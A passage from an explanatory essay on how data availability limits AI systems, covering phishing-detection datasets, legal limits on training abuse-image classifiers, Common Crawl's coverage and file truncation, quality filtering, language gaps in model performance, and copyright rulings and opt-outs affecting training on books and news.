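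Toth and colleagues summarise these tests as showing accuracy drops of up to 40 percentage points. The paper by Pajola and colleagues gives only F1 scores and puts the accuracy figures in an online repository. Some F1 scores fell by much more than 40 points. A detector trained on CEAS with naive Bayes, a simple word-counting method, had an F1 score of 0.83 on CEAS and 0 on the new mail.

Large language models did much better without any training on these datasets. Twelve of the 14 tested scored at least 0.8, and the best reached about 0.95. Their pretraining presumably included far more varied text than any phishing collection contains. But GPT-4o-mini generated both the phishing and the legitimate messages, and language models may be unusually good at classifying text of that kind. The older detectors may also have failed partly because the mail was artificial rather than because it was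 new. In a survey, 30 people rated the new phishing messages as more convincing than the old ones, averaging 3.41 out of 5 against 1.45 for Enron. These ratings support the claim that the new messages are better fakes, but do not show that they resemble what attackers send.

Detectors trained on old mail can still work well on recent mail. Das and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained on SpamAssassin and an old phishing collection, then tested on recent mail from their own server. Performance fell only from 99% to 98%. The size of the drop evidently depends on the test mail, so no single number describes how much old training data reduces performance.

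Researchers still use the Enron corpus despite these results. Pajola and colleagues needed it to compare their work with earlier studies. Toth and colleagues drew on public collections, including Enron, for a dataset with mail as recent as 2026. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) presents an artificial dataset of company mail and still cites the Enron corpus. EDRM, which once helped distribute the Enron mail, now argues for retiring it.

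### Providers that learn from their own users

Large e-mail providers do not depend on the Enron e-mails. A service such as Gmail handles a huge amount of current mail, with full headers and links, and its users label messages by marking them as spam. Security companies have similar advantages. One study in the survey by Das and colleagues used 1,467 spear-phishing messages from Symantec's mail-scanning service, far more than a university is likely to receive. In another, Google retrained a phishing-website detector daily on its own list of known phishing pages.

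Providers can also measure how rare attacks are, which is impossible with a dataset built to contain equal numbers of phishing and legitimate messages. Researchers studied 372 million e-mails from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, along with event logs, and they and the laboratory's security staff found 21 spear-phishing messages. A filter that wrongly flagged one legitimate message in a thousand could score very well on a balanced test, but it would have raised about 372,000 false alarms at the laboratory.

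The poor results of detectors trained on old mail are therefore weak evidence about Gmail. They matter mainly for academic research and small developers, as one would expect from Levendowski's argument about newcomers. But having current mail does not make a filter reliable. Toth and colleagues cite a study by Afane and colleagues in which filters including Gmail's spam filter and the commercial product Proofpoint became much less accurate after a language model rephrased the phishing messages.

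### Who may hold images of child sexual abuse

Developers of filters for child sexual abuse images face a much stricter limit on what they can train on. Downloading Enron's e-mail carries a small legal risk, but possessing these images is a crime in the United States and the United Kingdom, with narrow exceptions.

US federal law has no general research exception to its ban on possessing abuse images. It offers a defence to someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, but this does not cover a training set of thousands. Online services must report abuse images they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house, although federal law does not require them to search for them. Under the REPORT Act of 2024, they must keep the reported material for a year, and may keep it longer to reduce child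 exploitation. A large platform can therefore lawfully hold some material that a university cannot collect.

In the UK, courts treat downloading an abuse image as making one. A legitimate reason is a defence to a charge of possession if the accused can prove it, but a researcher cannot be sure in advance that a court will accept the reason. Police forces share a national database of images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed, works under an agreement between police and prosecutors.

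These rules protect the children in the pictures, who are harmed again when more people see the images. They also make other datasets difficult to check. In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory looked for abuse images in LAION-5B, a large collection of captioned pictures. Because he could not just open the suspicious files, he relied on automated tools and on outside organisations authorised to examine such material, including the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. They confirmed more than a thousand abuse images.

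### Matching known images and classifying new ones

Most detection avoids the need for training images by looking for copies of known pictures. When an organisation such as NCMEC confirms that a picture shows abuse, a program computes its hash, a short string of numbers that serves as a fingerprint. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, the best-known system, produces hashes that change little when someone resizes or slightly edits a picture. A service compares the hash of each uploaded picture with a list of hashes of confirmed abuse pictures, which it can hold without holding the pictures themselves.

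Matching pictures against a list of known abuse images makes few mistakes, because a person has already judged the original pictures. But it cannot find a picture that is not on the list, including any picture of a child whose abuse nobody has discovered. To find new pictures, a service needs a classifier that estimates from a picture's contents whether it shows abuse. Google announced such a classifier in 2018 and offers it to other organisations.

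Few organisations can train a classifier directly, because that requires examples of abuse. Others can combine lawful substitutes, such as a detector of adult nudity and a program that estimates age. This combination detects nudity and children rather than abuse, so it can flag a picture of a toddler in the bath and miss abuse that involves no nudity. Developers without lawful access to abuse images also cannot measure how many the combination misses.

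The law also limits testing of AI image generators. To find out whether a model can produce abuse images, a developer might have to produce one, which would be a crime. In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to run such tests. The US had no equivalent scheme then, so American developers had to rely on indirect checks, such as testing whether a model can produce adult sexual content and, separately, whether it can depict children. Permission to test a generator would not by itself provide images for training a detector.

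### The father who photographed his son for a doctor

A case that Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* in August 2022 shows the kind of mistake a classifier of new images can make. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked the parents for photographs for a doctor to review before a video appointment. The father's Android phone automatically copied the pictures to his Google account. The doctor diagnosed an infection and prescribed antibiotics.

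Two days after he took the photographs, Google disabled the father's account for what it called harmful content. He lost his e-mail, his contacts, years of family pictures and his phone number, which Google also provided. Google rejected his appeal. It had also reported him, and the San Francisco police obtained his data with a warrant. They concluded that no crime had occurred. The father told Google, but it still refused to restore his account. Hill also described a father in Texas with a very similar experience.

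The photographs were new, so no list of hashes could have contained them. They were innocent because a parent had taken them at a nurse's request and a doctor had used them to treat the child, but none of this was in the pictures or available to the filter. More training pictures would not have supplied this information, since an abuser could take a picture that looks the same.

Google defended its decision, telling Hill that people review what its software flags and that paediatricians had advised its reviewers on recognising medical pictures. The reviewers had seen no rash or redness in these photographs. Google also considered an older video it had found in the account a problem. The video showed a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. The father said he did not remember it but that it sounded like a private family moment he might have filmed one morning.

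Missing information explains why Google flagged the photographs, but it does not fully explain why the account stayed closed. By the end of 2021, the police had investigated the context and cleared him, and Google could have taken that into account. The company may think that restoring an abuser's account is so much worse than closing an innocent person's that it should almost never reverse such a decision. Whether that is reasonable depends partly on how often the filter is wrong. According to Hill, Google filed more than 600,000 reports of abuse material in 2021 and disabled over 270,000 accounts. Those totals do not separate mistakes from correct decisions, and outside researchers cannot lawfully collect the pictures they would need to measure the error rate.

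## What web archives leave out to save bandwidth and storage

Common Crawl, a free web archive used in many language-model datasets, publishes a new crawl most months. It cannot save the whole web, so it limits which pages it fetches and how much of each file it keeps. Developers then filter the crawl further because it is too large for them to read.

### From a web address to training text

The crawler finds addresses in links on pages it already knows and in sitemaps, which some websites publish to list their pages for crawlers. It finds far more addresses than it can fetch, so it favours popular sites. Common Crawl ranks sites by how easily they can be reached through links from other sites. According to a post in the mailing-list thread *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, Common Crawl samples sitemap links only from "important" domains. For its July 2017 crawl,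 it added 300 million new addresses within four links of 50 million popular home pages, and another 250 million sampled from the sitemaps of popular sites.

Common Crawl (2026) explains that the crawler estimates how often each page changes and returns less often to pages that rarely change. This leaves more time for new pages, but a developer who downloads only the latest crawl may miss pages that appear only in earlier ones.

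The crawler pauses between requests to avoid overloading the sites it visits. If it waited five seconds each time, it could fetch about 242,000 pages from one site in two weeks, which is a small part of a large forum. Most sites contribute far fewer. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (web server names, such as en.wikipedia.org), which averages 53 pages per host.

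When Common Crawl's crawler fetches a page, it saves the server's reply with some information about the request. It doesn't run the page's scripts, so any text they would load afterwards is missing. *July 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026) shows part of the record for Common Crawl's own home page, fetched on 10 July 2026. The 27,888-byte record includes the time, the address and a checksum, a short code that changes if the content changes.

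Finally, a program removes each page's code and keeps the text. The August 2026 crawl contains 360 tebibytes of uncompressed content (a tebibyte, or TiB, is about 1.1 terabytes). The compressed pages take up about 85 TiB, and the compressed text takes up only 5.84 TiB, or about 3 kilobytes per page. At a steady gigabit per second, the compressed pages would take almost nine days to download and the text about 14 hours.

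A group with a slow connection has a good reason to download only the text, but the quality suffers. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo et al., 2024) compares models trained on Common Crawl's ready-made text with models trained on text extracted from the full pages. The latter models performed better because the ready-made text contained too many menus and other clutter. Extraction can also lose information. If a program flattens a table into a line of numbers, a model may be unable to tell which column each number belongs to.

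### How much of the web a crawl contains

The share of the web that a crawl covers is hard to define. In *CC as % of the web?*, a discussion that began with a question from Allison (2025), Henry Thompson put Common Crawl's coverage at "0%, to quite a few decimal places", reasoning that the web has no limit. An online calendar, for instance, can link to the next month forever, and each month is a new page.

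A coverage percentage makes more sense for a limited group of sites. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) uses the overlap between crawls to estimate coverage for the German Academic Web, a separate archive that starts from about 150 university sites and stops after roughly 100 million records. Suppose two crawlers each independently take a random 46% of the available addresses on the same day. On average, 46% of the addresses in the first crawl will also be in the second, so the overlap gives an estimate of the coverage.

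The real crawls were months apart, and some addresses disappeared in between. If c is the coverage and α is the share of addresses that survive a year, the expected overlap between two crawls t years apart is

overlap(t) = c · αᵗ

The researchers fitted this curve to 15 crawls from 2013 to 2021 and extended it back to t = 0. They estimated c at 0.46 and α at 0.73. With these values, two crawls a year apart would share about 34% of their addresses, and half of all addresses would disappear in about 2.2 years.

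The 46% is probably too high, because the crawler did not choose pages at random. If it returns to the same well-linked pages each time, the overlap will be larger than chance would produce, and the formula will overestimate coverage. Later work by Common Crawl engineers supports this. They compared two ways of estimating coverage, on both the German archive and Common Crawl's own, and the estimates agreed only after the engineers allowed for a core of addresses that recur. The 46% also does not measure Common Crawl's coverage of the wider web.

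Many of the missing pages don't matter. Perhaps nobody needs an out-of-stock Amazon product page, the example in the mailing-list post about sitemaps, and a model can usually learn a well-known fact from another site. But the crawler is also less likely to fetch the minutes of a village council, because few sites link to them, and there may be no other copy.

Some pages would be missing from a web archive even if it had more storage. A crawler that follows public links cannot reach pages behind a login, such as private groups and most subscriber-only articles. It usually won't find records that appear only after someone fills in a search form, and it skips sites whose owners have opted out.

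### Files cut off at a size limit

Even when the crawler reaches a file, it may save only the beginning. Common Crawl cut files at 1 mebibyte (MiB), or 1,048,576 bytes, until its March 2025 crawl, when it raised the limit to 5 MiB. Common Crawl's *Content is truncated* says the limit exists because some files are enormous or never end, such as radio streams. An ordinary radio stream of 128 kilobits per second, recorded for the two weeks of a crawl, would fill 19 gigabytes, as much as 100,000 average pages.

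The size limit does little harm to ordinary web pages, because they are usually much smaller, and a long page keeps its beginning. It does more damage to PDFs, which store the index of their contents at the end of the file, so a program may be unable to read even the first page once the end is cut off. Reports, court filings and scientific papers are often PDFs, and they are among the longest documents on the web.

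Common Crawl's notice doesn't give the share of files it truncated, but a project on PDFs allows a rough estimate for that format. *Archiving enriched common crawl data?* (Allison, 2022) describes taking 6 million PDFs from a 2020 crawl and fetching 2 million truncated ones again. A third of the PDFs had been truncated if the 2 million were among the 6 million, or a quarter if they were additional. PDFs make up less than 1% of what the crawler fetches, so truncated PDFs were at most about a third of 1% of all files.

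The share should have fallen since, because the new limit is five times higher. Common Crawl's *No Truncation Indicator in WARC Records* reports that the crawler failed to flag some of the files it had cut, so counting only the flags gives too low a number.

### What keeping whole files would cost

Crawls from before and after the limit changed give a rough estimate of the extra bandwidth and storage needed to keep more of each file. The table compares Common Crawl's last crawl under the old limit, made in February 2025, with the October 2025 crawl reported in *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) and the August 2026 crawl.

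| Crawl | Limit per file | Pages | Uncompressed size | Average per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 1 MiB | 2.6 billion | 402 TiB | 170 kB |
| October 2025 | 5 MiB | 2.61 billion | 468 TiB | 197 kB |
| August 2026 | 5 MiB | 2.14 billion | 360 TiB | 185 kB |

The average page grew by 15 to 27 kilobytes, although some of this growth may have other causes, such as a different mix of sites. Across a crawl of 2.14 billion pages, that adds up to 32 to 58 terabytes. Cloud storage costs very roughly two cents per gigabyte per month, so the higher limit would add $640 to $1,160 a month per crawl, even if none of the extra data could be compressed.

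Keeping every PDF whole would not cost much more. If 1% of the 2.14 billion files are PDFs, a third of those are too long for the old limit, and the long ones average 10 megabytes, they would take up about 71 terabytes and cost about $1,400 a month to store. The compressed August crawl would cost about $1,900 a month at the same rate. Each new crawl would add to the bill, so after a year of monthly crawls the long PDFs would cost about $17,000 a month. Amazon hosts the archive for free, so Common Crawl also has to consider how much space it can reasonably ask for.

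These sums are tiny compared with what large developers spend on training. The crawler needs some limit because of the endless streams, but the limit could be higher for PDFs. In 2022, Allison suggested a special crawl, perhaps once a year, that would keep up to a gigabyte of each file. He had found refetching the truncated PDFs "a major pain" and wanted to spare others the work.

### What FinePDFs recovered

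Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, did that work on a much larger scale for its FinePDFs dataset, released in September 2025. Its team collected PDFs from 105 crawls made between 2013 and early 2025 and tried to download the truncated ones again. A program extracted the text from PDFs where it was readable. The team processed scanned pages with a model that recognises printed text in images, which takes far more computing power.

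The resulting dataset has about 3 trillion tokens from 475 million documents in 1,733 languages. The average document is about 6,300 tokens long, very roughly ten printed pages. Only some of the tokens come from files that the team fetched again, because the dataset also includes PDFs that Common Crawl had saved whole.

The team also trained small models to test whether the text was useful. A model trained on PDFs alone did nearly as well on standard tests as one trained on a strong mixture of web text, and a model trained on a mixture of both did better than either. The team recommended keeping PDFs below about a quarter of the training data. The results suggest that developers who left PDFs out lost something that more web pages did not replace. They don't show how much of the gain came from the truncated files, which would require comparing models trained with and without them.

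Going back for the files years later also recovers only those still online. If PDFs disappear as fast as web addresses on German university sites, only about a fifth of the PDFs from a 2020 crawl would still be online in 2025. The missing files would include reports from closed institutions and abandoned projects, and these reports may be less likely to have copies elsewhere.

### Why nobody can rebuild the videos in YouTube-8M

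Some datasets save space by replacing every original with a summary. *YouTube-8M* (Abu-El-Haija et al., 2016), a Google dataset for training programs to recognise the subjects of videos, covers about 8 million videos totalling 500,000 hours. The videos would have filled hundreds of terabytes, too much for most research groups to download, so Google published numbers computed from their frames instead.

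To produce these numbers, the researchers took one frame per second from the first six minutes of each video. They passed each frame through a neural network trained to recognise objects in ImageNet photographs, and kept the 2,048 numbers from one of its last layers. They then reduced these to 1,024 numbers and rounded each one to fit in a single byte. At that size, the whole dataset takes up less than two terabytes and fits on one hard disk.

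The dataset leaves out anything that happened between two sampled frames, such as which way a fast-moving ball went, and everything after the sixth minute. The first release had no sound, although Google later added features computed from the audio. The network that processed the frames had learned to distinguish kinds of objects, so it may have dropped details that don't help with this, such as small writing on a sign.

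A better model cannot restore these details from the released numbers. An uncompressed colour picture of 300 by 300 pixels takes up 270,000 bytes, and the summary takes up 1,024, so a great many different pictures must share each summary. If g is the program that computes the summary and two frames x₁ and x₂ have the same one, then for any later model f

g(x₁) = g(x₂), so f(g(x₁)) = f(g(x₂))

If two different video frames are stored as identical data, a model must give the same answer for both, even if one shows a sign that read "open" and the other a sign that read "closed". The model may guess well from the rest of the scene, but someone has to check the original video to find out what the sign said, and the uploader may have deleted it.

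The loss was acceptable for the task Google had in mind. A program usually doesn't need the writing on a sign to tell a cooking video from a football match, and many researchers could not have used the dataset at all if it had consisted of videos. But later researchers could use the dataset to study only what the 2016 summary had kept.

### Why programs judge the quality of pages

Once developers have the text of a crawl, they want to remove the worst of it, but there is too much for people to read. At one minute per page, reading the 2.14 billion pages of the August crawl would take about 36 million hours, which is a year's work for nearly 18,000 people and would cost over half a billion dollars at $15 an hour. A simple classifier that takes a millisecond per page would finish in 25 days on a single processor core.

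Some developers use lists of forbidden words, as C4's team did. Others score quality with a classifier trained to tell text they consider good from a random sample of the crawl. Pages that resemble the good text score high and stay in the dataset. For GPT-3, a language model from 2020, OpenAI's good examples came from Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

Using resemblance to these sources as a proxy for quality can favour some writers over others. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) rebuilt a GPT-3-style filter and applied it to articles from American high-school newspapers, which they could match to information about each school's location. The filter gave higher scores to articles from larger schools and from richer, better-educated and more urban areas.

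The filter did not reliably measure other things that people mean by quality either, so its preference for articles from those schools cannot easily be defended as a preference for better writing. It scored news from reliable and unreliable outlets about the same. For essays from an English-language exam, the topic predicted the filter's score better than the examiners' grade did. The study measured which texts the filter preferred, but did not test what language models lose when they are trained without the others.

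Newer research gives developers reason to keep such filters but also to doubt what they measure. In *The Data-Quality Illusion*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained models on text that a quality classifier had selected. The models did better on standard tests, but they did not always get better at predicting the good examples, as they should have if the selected text really resembled those examples. The paper's explanation is that the classifier rates only some of the good examples highly, so it may reject pages that resemble the rest.

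As with C4's word list, the loss will not show up in test scores unless the tests include the kinds of writing that the filter removes. According to its blog, Common Crawl now distributes quality scores from IBM's GneissWeb project with its data. Users therefore don't have to score the pages themselves, but if many of them adopt the same scores, their models may all miss the same text.

### Crawled text and performance in 30 languages

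The differences between languages are much larger than those between schools. In two large collections built from web crawls, English had about 35 trillion words, while Irish and Maltese, both official languages of the European Union, had fewer than 2 billion each (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026, *Language Equality has a Price*). Common Crawl is trying to add sites in more languages and has asked native speakers to check the suggested links.

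Hakimov and colleagues tested how well nine language models worked in 30 languages, including all 24 official EU languages. Two were commercial models available only through their developers' services, and seven were open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model played 14 dialogue games with or against copies of itself. In one game, a player describes a word without using certain related words, and in another, the players agree on what to throw out of a sinking hot-air balloon. Each model played 400 rounds per language, or 380 in Chinese, where one word game does not work.

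The score combines how often a model finished a game without breaking its rules and how well it did when it finished:

score = (% of games finished × average quality) / 100

Both parts run from 0 to 100, so a model that finishes 80% of its games with an average quality of 70 gets 56. The table gives the scores of five models.

| | GPT-5.4 (commercial) | Claude Opus 4.8 (commercial) | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Mistral-Large-3 |
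|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.8 | 84.4 | 65.6 | 64.8 | 54.6 |
| German | 90.7 | 85.5 | 67.3 | 70.1 | 49.4 |
| Latvian | 91.8 | 79.9 | 61.9 | 59.5 | 32.7 |
| Irish | 84.9 | 76.3 | 40.5 | 37.8 | 19.3 |
| Maltese | 92.0 | 75.6 | 45.4 | 64.3 | 12.3 |

Open-weight models generally did better in languages with more crawled text. The correlation between their scores and the logarithm of the number of words, which counts every tenfold increase equally, was 0.78. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the languages, was 0.72 for the open-weight models but 0.03 and 0.06 for the two commercial models.

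The near-zero correlations are less exact than they look. Each model played only one set of games per language, and GPT-5.4 scored 90 or more in 18 of the 30 languages, which leaves little variation to explain. Native speakers checked the translated games in only six languages, and some of the games seem to be faulty. In *Clean Up*, a cooperative sorting game, GPT-5.4 scored 99 or 100 in 28 languages but 5 in Spanish and Portuguese, where the other eight models scored 3 or less. Hakimov and colleagues attribute a few such results to errors in how the program reads the models' answers. Spanish and Portuguese have a lot of crawled text, so repairing the game would probably raise the correlations somewhat. The gap between commercial and open-weight models would remain, because both commercial models beat every open-weight model in all 24 EU languages.

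The commercial developers have not disclosed enough about their training data to show how they overcame the shortage of Irish and Maltese text. They have more money than most and could have paid for text that is not in the public crawls. They may instead have translated English text by machine, repeated the little Maltese text they had, or hired speakers to correct the models' answers. Their models may also be better at applying what they learned in one language to another. Model size alone is unlikely to explain the results, since Mistral-Large-3 has 675 billion parameters and did worse on average than two much smaller open-weight models.

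The contrast is less clear for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model that scored almost the same in Maltese as in English but far worse in Irish, which has a similarly small amount of crawled text. Something other than the size of the public crawls must have helped it in Maltese, and that advantage is not limited to closed models.

The test does show that a model can play these games well in a language with very little public text. That is good evidence about following instructions and using everyday words, which may carry over from other languages, but weak evidence about local knowledge. If only an uncrawled Maltese archive records the outcome of a local land dispute, improving the model's grammar will not supply that fact. Hakimov and colleagues suggest public broadcasters' archives as a source of more text, which could also supply some of the missing facts.

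The commercial models also cost more to use in smaller languages. Providers charge by the token, and the programs that divide text into tokens, called tokenisers, split words into more pieces when a language has little text. English averages about 1.4 tokens per word and Maltese about 3. Running all the games with GPT-5.4 cost $53.80 in Irish, more than twice the $24.70 it cost in English, and the Irish results were slightly worse.

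## What chatbots lose when copyright closes books and news

Copyright protects nearly every recent book and news article, and many owners object to developers training chatbots on them. Researchers who compared small models found that leaving out websites whose owners refuse to allow training barely changed scores on standard tests of general knowledge. The losses are larger for details that few other sources contain, such as the name of a character in an obscure novel.

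### What courts have decided

In the United States, the main question is whether training counts as fair use, the copyright exception that Levendowski hoped would free developers from relying on biased data. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the developer copied, and the effect on the work's market.

The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer on 29 September 2026. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, had built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. It trained the engine on memos that contained headnotes, the short summaries that editors at the research service Westlaw add to opinions. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the court called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case"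 and held that the headnotes are original enough for copyright. It also held that ROSS's use was not fair, because ROSS used the headnotes for much the same purpose as Westlaw and wanted to compete with it.

ROSS could have trained on the opinions themselves, which anyone may copy, but the headnotes were easier to use. According to the National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*, the court said that "ease is not a justification for copying". The court added in a footnote that ROSS's engine could not generate original text, unlike the models in the chatbot cases. The ruling therefore doesn't decide whether developers may train chatbots on copyrighted work.

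Two trial judges in California have ruled on chatbots, both for the developer, in June 2025. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) summarises the decisions. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge Alsup found that training a language model on books was fair use, and so was scanning printed books the company had bought. He did not excuse the copies Anthropic had downloaded from pirate websites. Anthropic settled that part of the case for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per work, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Chhabria ruled against 13 authors because they had offered no meaningful evidence that Meta's models would flood the market for their books. But he said such copying will often be illegal and companies will generally have to pay.

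The courts also disagree about lost licence fees. Chhabria rejected the authors' argument that Meta's training had cost them licensing income, while the appeals court found that a growing market for licensing headnotes weighed against ROSS. Lost fees are hard to count as harm because developers need a licence only if training without one is illegal, which is what the judge has to decide. The next major ruling may come from New York, where OpenAI asked the court in September 2026 to find that pretraining on news articles is fair use. The court had not ruled by early November.

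If other courts follow Alsup, a developer with enough money can still use books. Anthropic's settlement implies about 500,000 works. At an assumed $20 each, buying that many printed books would cost $10 million before scanning, a small fraction of what Anthropic agreed to pay. A university group may not have $10 million, so it would still have a reason to choose low-friction data.

The European Union gives owners a more direct way to refuse. Its 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, if they have lawful access to the works and the owner has not reserved the right. Owners of online works can reserve it in a machine-readable form. In Like Company v Google, a Hungarian court has asked the EU's Court of Justice whether training a chatbot involves copying in the legal sense and, if so, whether this exception covers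 it.

### How websites opt out

Websites usually use a small text file called robots.txt to tell crawlers what they may fetch. The file can name particular crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot or Common Crawl's CCBot, and exclude them from all or part of a site. It works only if the crawler's operator respects it, because the file itself can't block access.

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) traces how opt-outs spread among the sites that contribute the most blocked pages to FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational text from Common Crawl. A few blocked the Chinese company ByteDance's crawler as early as 2021. From mid-2023 the sites began to block OpenAI's crawler, and by mid-2024 those of several other large companies. Most of the sites cover news, science or health.

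Common Crawl respects the robots.txt file as it stands on the day of a crawl. If a newspaper opted out in 2023, its articles from 2019 may still be in the older crawls, and a developer who wants to honor the opt-out has to remove them. When Fan and colleagues did this for FineWeb-Edu, using the opt-outs in force in January 2025, they removed 8% of its tokens.

Opt-outs and copyright exclude different pages. The medical journal publisher BioMed Central and the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange are both among the 50 sites with the most removed pages, although BioMed Central's articles and Stack Exchange users' posts carry licences that let anyone reuse them. Conversely, a blogger may hold the copyright in every post without using robots.txt to opt out.

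### A test of what models know about particular books

Books are useful for studying the effect of missing text because researchers know the contents of one large collection, Books3. It contains about 196,000 books from Bibliotik, a website for sharing pirated e-books. The programmer Shawn Presser formatted them for training language models. Meta is known to have used Books3, but most developers do not disclose which books they train on.

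Jia and Nagaraj (2025), in *Cloze Encounters*, tested whether models know more about books in the Books3 collection. They took 12,916 books, 6,349 of them in Books3, and chose up to 100 short passages from each. Each passage contained exactly one name, which they removed and asked the model to supply. For example, the missing name in "Stay gold, ____, stay gold", from S. E. Hinton's novel *The Outsiders*, is Ponyboy. They did not tell the model which book a passage came from. A model's accuracy for a book is the share of the book's missing names that it supplied correctly.

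*Speak, Memory* (Chang, Soni and colleagues, 2023) introduced the test and applied it to passages from 571 works of fiction, removing only the names of people. One of the researchers tried to fill in the names from the passages alone and got none right. Always answering "Mary" would have been right 0.6% of the time. GPT-4 named the missing character in 98% of the passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76% of those from the first Harry Potter book. It did far worse on less famous fiction, averaging 2.0% for novels in English from outside the US and UK and 1.7% for a group of novels by Black authors.

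When GPT-4 gave a wrong name, the name was about four times as likely to be associated with the books it had memorized best as with those it had memorized least. Users may not notice such errors, because a name from a famous novel sounds plausible in an obscure one.

Jia and Nagaraj's version is easier in some ways, because about 70% of their books with a known genre were nonfiction and the missing name could be a place or an organisation. A model that was never trained on a history of the US Supreme Court can still fill in Washington as the missing city. Overall accuracy therefore reflects both memory of the book and general knowledge.

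### Using publication years to measure the effect

Comparing models' scores on books in Books3 with their scores on other books would not be enough to show the effect of training on Books3. People who share pirated e-books may prefer popular titles, which a model could also learn about from reviews, fan sites and quotations. Models would then score higher on the books in Books3 even if no developer had used the collection.

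Jia and Nagaraj therefore used the year of publication as what statisticians call an instrument, a variable that changes whether a book was included but should not otherwise affect the result. Books3 covers some years much better than others. Almost 14% of its books come from 2013 and 2014 alone, probably because Bibliotik's users were especially active then, and few come from after 2018. For each book, the researchers calculated the share of all Books3 titles published in the same year. Leaving aside their adjustments for popularity, they then estimated

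effect of inclusion = Cov(accuracy, share) / Cov(inclusion, share)

where inclusion is 1 for a book in Books3 and 0 for any other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Books3 contains 80% of the sampled books from well-covered years and 30% of those from other years. If a model fills in 12.7% of the names in the first group and 11.3% in the second, the difference is 1.4 percentage points. That difference results from including 50% more of the books, so including a book is worth 1.4 / 0.5 = 2.8 points.

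The table shows the estimates for the six models.

| Model | Average accuracy | Gain from Books3, in points | Gain relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | 2.8 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 2.3 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15% | 1.3 | 9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14% | 1.0 | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | 1.1 | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 0.1 | none detected |

A gain of 23% means only about three more correct names in 100 passages. The 95% confidence intervals for Claude and Gemini run from about 0.1 to 2 points, so the true effects could be close to zero.

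The effect was larger for books with few reviews on Goodreads. Jia and Nagaraj suggest that a model can learn about a popular book from summaries, reviews and other texts, and so gains less from the book itself. Chang and colleagues' results support this. GPT-4 tended to be more accurate on books when Google found short extracts from them more often on the web. The rank correlation was 0.74 for books published before 1928 and 0.37 for later books.

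For books with more than 1,000 reviews, however, inclusion in Books3 appeared to make the models less accurate. Jia and Nagaraj call this puzzling. A likely explanation is that many of the most-reviewed books are classics from years that Books3 barely covers, and models answer questions about them well anyway because complete copies are widely available online. If so, the year of publication affects accuracy independently of Books3, which the method assumes does not happen. Very recent books cause a similar problem. A model that finished training in 2021 cannot have learned about the characters in a novel from 2023, with or without Books3. The estimates for obscure books may be more reliable, but the results for popular books show that adjusting for popularity did not remove every problem.

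The study also cannot show that a particular company used Books3. Other pirated collections may have many books from the same years, and training on one of those would produce a similar pattern. The researchers got the text of their test books from another pirate library, Libgen. A developer who trained on all of Libgen would have the comparison books too, which would make the measured effect smaller. This might be why Claude, Gemini and the larger Llama scored higher overall than the GPT models but gained less from Books3.

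### Does remembering names count as performance?

The law professor Matthew Sag objects to the paper describing its results as effects on the "performance" of language models. In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, he argues that filling in names measures memorisation of a text, while people value chatbots for abilities such as summarising, translating and following instructions. He adds that the task is almost the same as pretraining, in which a model predicts missing text, so it is bound to be sensitive to whether the model has seen the passage. Publication years may help isolate the effect of Books3, but only on this one score. Sag worries that courts and policymakers will read the headline claim and miss the study's stated limitations.

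Sag is right that the study is weak evidence about general ability. A model could supply three more names per 100 passages and be no better at drafting a letter. So the result doesn't show how much a developer who wants a better general assistant should pay for books.

But he goes too far in saying that the score reveals "almost nothing" about performance. A reader who asks a chatbot about a little-known novel wants it to identify the characters. Chang and colleagues also found that GPT models were better at estimating when a book first appeared, and how much time passes in a passage, if they had memorised more of the book. These results show that the loss extends beyond filling in blanks, though they do not show that reading novels improves a model's translation, because the tasks still concern the same books.

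To measure how the disputed text affects a model's general ability, researchers have to train the same model with and without it. Nobody outside the companies can do that with a commercial chatbot, but Fan and colleagues did it with smaller models.

### Training with and without opted-out pages

Fan and colleagues define the data compliance gap as the difference between a model trained on a collection as it is and one trained on the same collection without the pages of sites that have opted out. Everything else stays the same, so differences in the two models' test results come from the removed pages or from chance.

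The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. For a third model, they also removed 1,158 news publishers from the data, about another 4% of the tokens, to simulate a future in which the whole industry opts out. The table gives each model's average on ten standard tests and its score on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about events and details in *New York Times* articles.

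| Training data | Ten standard tests | *New York Times* questions |
|---|---|---|
| All pages | 42.5 | 28.9 |
| Without opted-out sites | 42.8 | 27.5 |
| Also without 1,158 news publishers | 42.6 | 27.3 |

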